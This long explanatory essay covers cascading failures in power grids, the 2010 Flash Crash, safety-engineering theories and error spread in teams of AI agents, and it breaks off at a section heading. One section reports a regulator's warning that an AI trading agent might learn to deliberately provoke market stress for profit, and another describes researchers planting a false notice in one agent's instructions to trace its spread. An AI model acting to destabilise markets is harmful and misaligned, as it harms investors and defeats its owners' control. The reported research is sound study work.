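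In simulations of power grids, measures that prevent small blackouts can eventually make large ones more common. A plausible reason is that utilities learn from small blackouts where the grid is weak, and without them, utilities keep adding load instead of strengthening lines. Because the simulations use simple rules for investment, they show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in a real grid.

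The 2003 investigation found examples of how margins disappear. One FirstEnergy employee told investigators that alarms often failed, so their failure that day did not surprise him. FirstEnergy rated the Sammis–Star line to carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of electrical load), while its neighbours and the regional coordinators assumed 950 for normal use and 1,076 in an emergency. Operators in two control rooms can therefore disagree about whether the same line has any margin left. The Task Force could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged, so the difference is not evidence of commercial pressure.

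### Networks that depend on each other

Unlike a branching process, some models include the layout of the grid. Some of these add a second network, because power stations need computers to control them and computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, model two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network.

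The cascade begins when some nodes in the power network fail at random. The computers that depend on them fail too, which splits the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, and the power nodes that depend on them fail in turn, which breaks up the power network further. The failures pass back and forth until both networks are stable or have collapsed.

A single network whose nodes have an average of four randomly placed links each keeps a large connected cluster until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse when 39 per cent of the nodes in one of them fail. Just before the collapse, about 31 per cent of the nodes in each network still work, and just after it, almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, contrasts this abrupt collapse with the gradual decline of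 a single network, which would give an engineer more warning.

Well-connected hubs make a single network more robust to random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues find that when networks depend on each other, having a few hubs and many sparsely connected nodes makes them more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

The model's strictest assumption is that a node fails as soon as it loses its partner. In Ohio, the power lines kept working after the alarm program failed, and the Harding–Chamberlin line did not touch a tree until 51 minutes later. The frozen software kept people from responding to the line failures but did not cause them. This is a weaker form of dependence, and it gives people time to recover if they notice the problem.

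Models based only on a map have a more basic problem. When a line fails, its power spreads over all the remaining routes, not only the shortest or nearest ones. How much each route takes depends on its electrical resistance and similar properties, so the line most affected may be far away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network, and compared two map-based measures with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates power flows.

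One map-based measure was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a point on the grid can no longer reach. Over all the simulations, its correlation with blackout size was 0.477, which means it accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Many failures that cut connectivity by less than 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

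The measures also gave different results for which substations most needed protection. Connectivity loss suggested that the most dangerous substations to lose were those with the most links, while the power-flow model suggested they were those carrying the most power. Removing the ten busiest substations blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random ones and 5 per cent for the ten least busy. An earlier map-based study had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded substations could cause disproportionately large failures, so a utility that relied on it could have protected the wrong sites.

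Hines and colleagues see some value in maps. Averaged over many simulations, targeted attacks did more damage than random failures by every measure. Their own model is also a simplification, in which lines disconnect because of overloads. It would not have predicted the loss of Harding–Chamberlin at 44 per cent of its rating, but it could have helped show which lines would be strained next.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

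On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, together about half the 2003 total. Restoring the grid took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

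This was the first blackout in Europe in which the cascade spread through excessively high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they disconnect automatically to avoid damage if the voltage rises too far. Once disconnected, they no longer absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

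ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

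Dobson and colleagues suggest weighting failures by their importance, so λ can be roughly estimated from the megawatts lost. If each of the three groups of disconnections caused the next, λ was (727 + 928)/(355 + 727), or about 1.5, well above the critical value. This crude estimate comes from a single event that attracts attention only because it became a blackout. It also omits small rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected.

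As in Ohio, the initial loss was small. The 355 megawatts lost in Granada equalled about 1 per cent of the demand that Spain and Portugal eventually lost. Spain allowed its highest-voltage lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so they could run close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Like the relays in 2003, these settings helped turn a local disturbance into a collapse.

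Some earlier safety measures had also reduced the margin. That morning, Spanish and French operators had damped oscillations in the power flows of the European grid. Their measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest on manually, and the cascade was too fast for that.

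The blackout in Spain started a dispute about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), in a news article on the expert panel's final report, describe doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. The government and some experts denied that these caused the blackout. The panel's findings don't fully support either side. Renewable generators in Spain mostly ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, which contributed to the collapse. But some conventional generators also failed to control voltage as required, and the panel considers the technology for the necessary fixes already available. This suggests that the problem was how Spain controlled voltage, which it can change without giving up solar and wind power.

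Automatic systems in both countries cut off demand as the grid failed, but could not prevent a blackout. In Ohio, cutting demand early would have relieved overloaded lines. In Spain, the problem was high voltage, and cutting demand could raise it further because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. ENTSO-E's panel recommends redesigning these emergency systems to deal with rapid changes in voltage.

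## The stock market Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next 15 minutes. No economic news explained either movement. The blackouts involved failed lines and badly set relays, but most of the trading programs in the Flash Crash worked as their owners had designed them, and the harm came from the way their rules combined.

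### Twenty minutes of selling

In September 2010, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for share trading and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, published their joint findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to the report, the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index.

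At 14:32 a mutual fund company, which journalists identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. An earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

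High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold few contracts at a time, bought some of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. With few other buyers, they sold many to one another. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's rule counted all this trading as volume, which let the program sell faster.

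Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, gives the size of the waiting buy orders:

| Time | E-minis that traders had offered to buy |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 |
| 14:40 | 15,000 |
| About 14:45 | About 1,000 |

Traders could easily have missed the disappearance of orders because the first to vanish were further from the current price. Orders close to the current price had been stable for most of the day, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell.

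At 14:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds to stop a chain of further sales. Traders could enter or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the selling program went on selling its remaining contracts, which numbered about 40,000.

The prices of some individual shares collapsed after the pause. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn, and they told investigators that they had reached their risk limits or suspected their price data were wrong. Procter & Gamble fell 23 per cent and, with too few buyers, was 36 per cent below its earlier price a minute later. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 14:40. Exchanges cancelled these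 trades, so anyone who had sold Accenture for a cent got the shares back, but sales of Procter & Gamble at its low stood because it had fallen by less than 60 per cent.

### Disputed causes

Many people doubted that one order could move such a large market, since it amounted to less than 4 per cent of a day's E-mini trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated its effect with a formula fitted to about 400,000 earlier institutional orders. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61 per cent, but the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. Other assumptions about volatility and the links between markets raise the prediction to at most 2.91 per cent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that prices fell further because the order was sold so quickly. Other traders may take very fast selling as a sign of bad news, and prices recover when no bad news arrives.

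*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The combined holdings of high-frequency traders and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the difference. The slower market makers changed how they traded during the decline, but the high-frequency traders did not.

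This weakens the popular accusation that high-frequency traders suddenly began trading in ways that hurt the market. However, a trading rule can be harmless on an ordinary day and still make a fall worse when buyers are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues also supplied some of the analysis in the joint report, so its agreement with their paper isn't independent confirmation.

In 2015 US authorities blamed a second seller, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao pleaded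 guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to one year of home detention.

Sarao's guilty plea does not establish that his spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same title, examined E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond. They found almost no relationship between order imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders sat, and later price movements. They consider it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash, although they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to it. Sarao had also spoofed the market for years without a similar crash.

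A third explanation is fragmentation, the division of trading among many exchanges. Traders called arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive, which also connects buyers on one exchange with sellers on another. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers "suggestive evidence" that this link broke. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this drift were the first to crash. At one point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers would pay for a fund that tracks the same index. Yueshen estimates that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

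Madhavan's *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012) also finds that fragmentation helps explain extreme price movements. Fragmentation explains the one-cent trades in individual shares better than it explains the first fall in the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange. The evidence best supports the large order and the shortage of buyers as causes of that first fall. But nobody can rerun the afternoon without the order, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know the rules most of the trading programs followed.

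### How the rules fed on each other

A small invented market shows how harmless rules can combine to cause a crash. It has three kinds of program:

- A seller sells 10 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute.
- Fast traders hold nothing for long. They pass each contract among themselves until a long-term buyer takes it.
- Eight long-term buyers are present at first. After any minute in which the price falls by at least 0.1 per cent, half of them leave, but the last one always stays.

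Other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute throughout. With eight buyers, each contract from the seller changes hands twice, and every 1,000 contracts sold lower the price by 0.1 per cent of its starting value. Halving the number of buyers doubles both the number of times each contract changes hands and the fall in price.

| Minute | Buyers | Contracts the seller sells | Times each changes hands | Total volume | Fall in price |
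|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 12,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 1,200 | 4 | 14,800 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 1,480 | 8 | 21,840 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 2,184 | 16 | 44,944 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 4,494 | 16 | 81,910 | 3.6% |

In the first minute, the sale adds 2,000 contracts to the volume, so the seller sells 200 more in the second minute. The price has also fallen enough for four buyers to leave. Traders now resell each contract more times before someone keeps it, which adds more to the volume and makes the next sale larger. There are fewer buyers for that larger sale, so the price falls further.

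The strength of the loop is the number of extra contracts the seller sells next minute for each one it sells now. With eight buyers, the strength is 10 per cent of 2, or 0.2, and the seller's pace would settle at 1,250 contracts a minute. With one buyer, it is 1.6, so sales keep accelerating. The critical value is 1, as with the propagation rate λ in a blackout, and the loop's strength rises past it between the third minute and the fourth.

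The loop can also run backwards. If all eight buyers returned for the sixth minute, the seller would sell 8,191 contracts and the price would fall by only 0.8 per cent. In the seventh minute, the seller would sell about 2,600. This resembles the real recovery, in which the price rose while the large seller was still selling. (The invented market has no rule for raising prices, so it can only stop falling.)

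### Why adding up the programs' risks fails

Now suppose an analyst tests the seller's rule and the buyers' rule separately, starting from a market in which the seller sells a fixed 1,000 contracts a minute and all the buyers stay. The total falls over five minutes would be:

| | Buyers stay | Buyers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sells 1,000 a minute | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Seller sells 10 per cent of volume | 0.6% | 6.3% |

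The seller's volume rule alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the original fall of 0.5 per cent, and the buyers' rule alone adds 1.8. Together, the rules produce a fall of 6.3 per cent, compared with the 2.4 per cent that their separate effects would add up to. Most of the increase therefore comes from the interaction between them.

Calculating p × S for each program has the same problem. It requires a single probability that a buyer will leave, but that probability is close to zero in a calm market and close to one after a sharp fall. It also requires a single severity for a sale of 1,000 contracts, but such a sale lowers the price by 0.1 per cent with eight buyers and by 0.8 per cent with one. An analyst who measured both correctly at 14:30 on 6 May would have had the wrong figures by 14:45, because the programs themselves had changed them.

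A worksheet of failure modes would also have few entries, because a program that sells 9 per cent of volume as instructed has not failed. A careful engineer might still have written "no price limit" in the seller's row, but could not have rated its severity without knowing what the fast traders and buyers would do.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident and concluded that some systems will have such accidents however well people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that people have little time or slack to intervene.

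A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem takes weeks to spread and someone can usually fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways that engineers understand. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, so sooner or later several small failures combine in a way that staff cannot understand in time. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though he accepts that they may be rare.

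Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage both properties well, because complex interactions call for local staff who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds interactions. Perrow therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power, but keeping and improving systems such as air travel, where the benefits were large and accidents less catastrophic.

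The Flash Crash fits this description in several ways, partly because a safety device may have made matters worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast. The CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, says that Procter & Gamble and Accenture kept falling because orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. CME had an interest in blaming the share markets. The firms Berman's team interviewed said the slowdowns had not hindered their own trading, though they saw them as a sign of extreme volatility.

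Perrow's theory is hard to test because it has no scale for complexity or coupling, and after an accident an analyst can nearly always find some of each. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and fast-moving, and found remarkably few serious accidents. Their findings do not refute the claim that accidents are inevitable in the long run, but a regulator needs to know whether "the long run" means ten years or ten thousand. People can also loosen coupling, for example by pausing trading.

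### Leveson's constraints

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable parts do not guarantee it. In her account, accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraints that keep interactions between the parts safe. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably registered a vibration from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early, even though the legs and the software both did what their specifications required.

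Leveson's method begins with the losses to avoid and the constraints that would prevent them. The analyst then draws the controllers (people, programs and organisations), the actions each can take and the information each receives. For each action, the analyst asks whether taking it or failing to take it could be dangerous, and whether it could come too early, come too late or last too long.

One constraint on the selling program is that it must not sell faster than buyers can absorb. Selling quickly is dangerous when there are few buyers, and the program had no information about how many there were. It used trading volume instead, which rose as buyers disappeared. Berman also concludes from the investigation that high volume doesn't always mean a market can absorb a large sale. The remedy is a limit on price or speed, which an analyst could have found without estimating the probability of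 a crash.

### The risk assessors' reply

A risk assessor can answer that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk covers the Flash Crash, because "a large sale begins, buyers leave, and fast traders inflate the volume" is a scenario like any other. The assessor can model it with an event tree, or with a simulation when there are too many paths to list. Assigning one probability and severity to each component is a mistake that good risk assessments avoid.

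Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with large sell orders and found that the probability of another flash crash depends on the number of fast traders who take up other people's offers, relative to the number of slower, long-term traders. A regulator could watch that ratio, or use the simulation to compare a speed limit with a price limit.

The assessor also objects that the alternatives do not rank risks. An exchange using Leveson's method might identify 200 unsafe actions and have no way to tell which deserves attention first. Perrow's categories can suggest that a market is dangerous, but not whether to spend an extra million dollars on better price data or a better trading pause.

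Leveson replies that probabilities for software errors and human decisions are often guesses, and that ranking by guesses can be worse than not ranking. This is a serious problem for a market, where a firm can rewrite its program overnight. But an exchange with a limited budget will rank the 200 actions somehow, and a simulation at least makes its assumptions visible. Leveson's questions are also a good way to find scenarios that a list of broken parts would omit, and the exchange can then simulate them to see which cause the largest losses under a wide range of assumptions.

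### Trading halts since 2010

Berman compares the uncoordinated pauses of 6 May to a stadium in which half the spectators stand and half sit. Within months, US exchanges began to pause any large company's shares on every exchange at once if the price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. By October 2010 they had paused about a dozen stocks this way. From 2013 a new system replaced these pauses by blocking trades outside a band around the recent price, so a one-cent trade in Accenture could no longer go through. The new system pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

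The new system faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. The price bands prevented absurd prices, but many funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because arbitrageurs could not price a fund while trading in some of those shares was paused.

A separate rule pauses the whole US share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day. It halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the pause. Investors had real bad news to absorb, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses, so these lower closes do not show that the pauses failed.

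China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and a full-day closure after a 7 per cent fall. Both were triggered on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the system. The limits were probably reached so quickly partly because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, so the rules encouraged the selling they were meant to control. The two limits were also close together, which left little room for prices to settle after the first pause.

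Even in 2010, the pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large share fund arrived with growing delays during the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed began to label these reports as late. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. Berman's interviews are evidence against this, since most of the firms that supplied buy orders used faster, private data feeds. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary and suggest that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

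### AI trading agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules people had written. An AI trading agent can develop its own strategy from experience, so its owner may not know how it will react to a falling market. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that such an agent might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make that stress more likely. The committee also worried that firms using similar models might all sell at once.

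These are warnings about what could happen, and the committee did not attribute any past crash to an AI agent. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms described only 2 per cent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. That figure covers every use, from fraud detection to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data on how firms use it.

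In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. A stress test for trading agents would need to run many of them in one simulated market, where each agent's orders change the prices the others respond to. A firm that tests its agent only on recorded prices, such as those of 6 May 2010, will miss this feedback, because recorded prices stay the same however much the agent sells.

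## Errors passed along in teams of AI agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or act in the same environment. For example, one agent might collect sales figures, another analyse them and a third write the report. If the first agent copies a figure wrongly, the other two may use the wrong figure, or one of them may notice and correct it. Tests of a single agent, such as one handling airline bookings, can't show which will happen.

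### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects errors, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent.

Correction changes this a great deal. Suppose an agent that receives sound work spoils it 5 per cent of the time, and an agent that receives faulty work repairs it with probability c. If x is the chance that the work is faulty before a step, the chance afterwards is

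(1 − c) × x + 0.05 × (1 − x)

Starting with sound work, this gives:

| Chance that an agent repairs faulty work | Work sound after 10 steps | Work sound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 73% | 67% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

The chance of success falls towards zero as the chain gets longer unless agents repair faults, in which case it levels off at c/(c + 0.05), where c is the chance that an agent repairs an existing fault. Even agents that repair only one fault in ten would deliver sound work two-thirds of the time after 100 steps.

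Errors can also grow as they pass between agents. For example, one wrong exchange rate in the first step may put a mistake in every table that follows. This growth is called amplification, and the opposite, when an error shrinks, is called attenuation. Researchers usually express the change as a factor, the final amount of error divided by the initial amount. A factor above 1 means amplification and a factor below 1 means attenuation, much as 1 is the dividing line for the propagation rate λ in a blackout.

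Researchers have measured error in different ways, including the extra work that errors cause, the share of agents that repeat a false statement, and the share of claims in an answer that lack support. The same team could amplify an error by one measure and reduce it by another.

### Kim and colleagues' factor of 17

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of team layouts. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested in five layouts on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Every layout had the same tools, the same prompts and about the same total budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The members of a team therefore had to share a budget that a single agent could use alone.

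| Layout | How the agents work | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator hands out work and checks it | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
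| Hybrid | A coordinator checks the work, and agents also talk to one another | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The single agent failed 53.4 per cent of its tasks, so no layout could have failed even twice as often. Independent agents failed 63 per cent, or 1.18 times as often, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as the single agent. The 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, though the average success rates in the table imply a range from 0.98 for debating agents to 1.18 for independent ones.

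The amplification factor instead measures how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimated it by analysing the tokens in records of the agents' runs, but their main text gives no formula. The figure for independent agents is especially hard to interpret, because agents that never exchange messages can't misunderstand one another, and the paper's classification of errors shows no coordination failures for them. These agents also took only 58 per cent more turns than a single agent.

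The paper's comparison of factual error rates is easier to understand. Independent agents had a rate 4.6 per cent higher than a single agent's, while layouts in which agents or a coordinator checked the work reduced the rate by 22.7 per cent on average. These results also support the conclusion that checking limits the spread of errors, but the difference is far smaller than the amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

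Kim and colleagues also tested whether the factor predicts performance, using a regression, which estimates each variable's contribution while holding the others constant. It did not, either alone (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools a task required (p = 0.332). The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A higher factor was associated with worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this was not among the three results that remained significant after correction for testing many variables at once.

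Kim and colleagues gave each layout a single value for the factor and applied it to all six benchmarks, so the regression included only five values of the factor. It could hardly separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between layouts. The regression therefore doesn't show that the spread of errors is unimportant, but an engineer shouldn't put 17.2 into a risk calculation.

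The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a coordinated team solved 63.1 per cent of tasks and a single agent 34.9 per cent, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a benchmark of crafting items in Minecraft, the single agent solved 56.8 per cent, the coordinated team 28.2 per cent and the independent team 17 per cent. Each crafting step depends on the one before, so little of the work could be divided among agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item, while the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

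The ranking of layouts may also change as models improve. When Kim and colleagues tried their equation on GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, it predicted that the hybrid layout would do best with all three, but that layout did not do best with any of them. Independent teams of the Gemini models slightly outperformed a single agent.

### How a false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how an error spread through teams of AI agents. They built teams of three or four agents, with roles such as architect, programmer and reviewer, in six popular software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source into the first agent's instructions. Then they counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

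| Layout | Framework | Share of agents that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Chain | LangChain | 89.2% |
| Star, with a central agent | LangGraph | 100% |
| Star, with a central agent | CrewAI | 100% |
| Mesh, where all agents read the same conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
| Mesh, where all agents read the same conversation | CAMEL | 100% |

In the chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the whole team once the central agent adopted it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within about three messages. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it.

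Where the error started mattered more than how the agents were connected. When Xie and colleagues planted it with the central agent of a star, it reached the whole team, but when they planted it with an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. A worksheet with a single severity for "states a false fact" would hide this difference, as with the power lines in Ohio.

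These figures describe an error that began in an agent's instructions, which agents are trained to follow. They measure how far an accepted error can spread, but not how often agents make such errors.

Xie and colleagues model the spread with two numbers. An agent that reads one colleague's erroneous message adopts the error with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it in the next round with probability δ. If k colleagues repeat the error, the chance that an agent adopts it in that round is

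1 − (1 − β)^k

In a mesh of five agents, the best fit for β, the chance that an agent adopts an error it hears from one colleague, was 0.37. At that rate, an agent that heard the error from all four colleagues would adopt it 84 per cent of the time. The formula treats each repetition as an independent chance of adoption, even when all four colleagues copied the error from the same place.

A small error should grow at first if

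β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, is a number that mathematicians calculate from the map of who reads whose messages. It is 2 for a star of five agents and 4 for a mesh of five. With the fitted values, the left side is 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh, far above δ, which was 0 and 0.025.

The rule fails for a simple chain, though. If messages travel only forwards, ρ is 0 and the rule predicts that any error will fade. But in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues used to fit their model, 92 per cent of the agents ended up with the planted text. The rule detects errors that can circulate and reinforce themselves, but in a chain an error can reach the last agent in a single pass. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

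The text planted in that experiment was a random codeword, which the agents had no reason to doubt. The near-zero fitted values of δ therefore show that agents kept copying a meaningless codeword, not that they rarely correct statements they could recognise as false.

### When errors shrink

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found the opposite pattern. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, half with two agents and half with three. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split each answer into separate claims, compared these with reference facts and a language model's judgement, and scored the answer for hallucination from 0 to 1.

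| | First agent | Last agent | Factor | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 79.5% to 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 78.9% to 76.9% |

Both factors are below 1, so the chains reduced hallucinations. The design also lists chains of five and seven agents, but the results cover only chains of two and three. They do not show whether the score would keep falling in longer chains.

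Some of the fall comes from the choice of models. In the main experiment, each model's average score exactly matches the average at one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA had the lowest hallucination score of the three. A chain that always ends with the lowest-scoring model would appear to reduce errors even if no agent used another's output.

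A separate test of all six possible orders helps to distinguish the effect of working in a chain from the effect of which model answers last. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, but chains that ended with it averaged about 0.332, so reading two earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about a fifth. Chains that ended with LLaMA averaged 0.267, a further 0.065 lower. On these figures, a little over half of the fall in the three-agent chains came from working in a chain, and the rest came from which model answered last.

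The drop in factual accuracy has a simple explanation too. Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It remained wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
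| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting claims can lower a hallucination score without correcting anything. If an answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and the next agent deletes two false claims and two true ones, the false share falls from 40 to 33 per cent, but the reader loses two true claims. A single agent with access to retrieved documents had a hallucination score of 0.33 to 0.35, depending on the part of the paper. This was worse than the three-agent chain's score, but the single agent was more accurate, at 80 to 82 per cent. Access to a good source may therefore help someone who needs a complete answer more than two extra agents would.

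The two experiments' results may differ so much because later agents could check the facts in one but not in the other. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents wrote about well-known subjects, so a later model could recognise an earlier mistake about photosynthesis from its own training. Xie and colleagues' agents had no independent way of knowing whether a project had moved to a new data source. If this explanation is right, a team will tend to correct errors of general knowledge but pass on errors about a particular customer, file or project. Many of the facts in an office task are specific in this way. Neither paper tests the explanation directly, and a fair test would plant both kinds of error in the same team.

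### Predicting the team from its members

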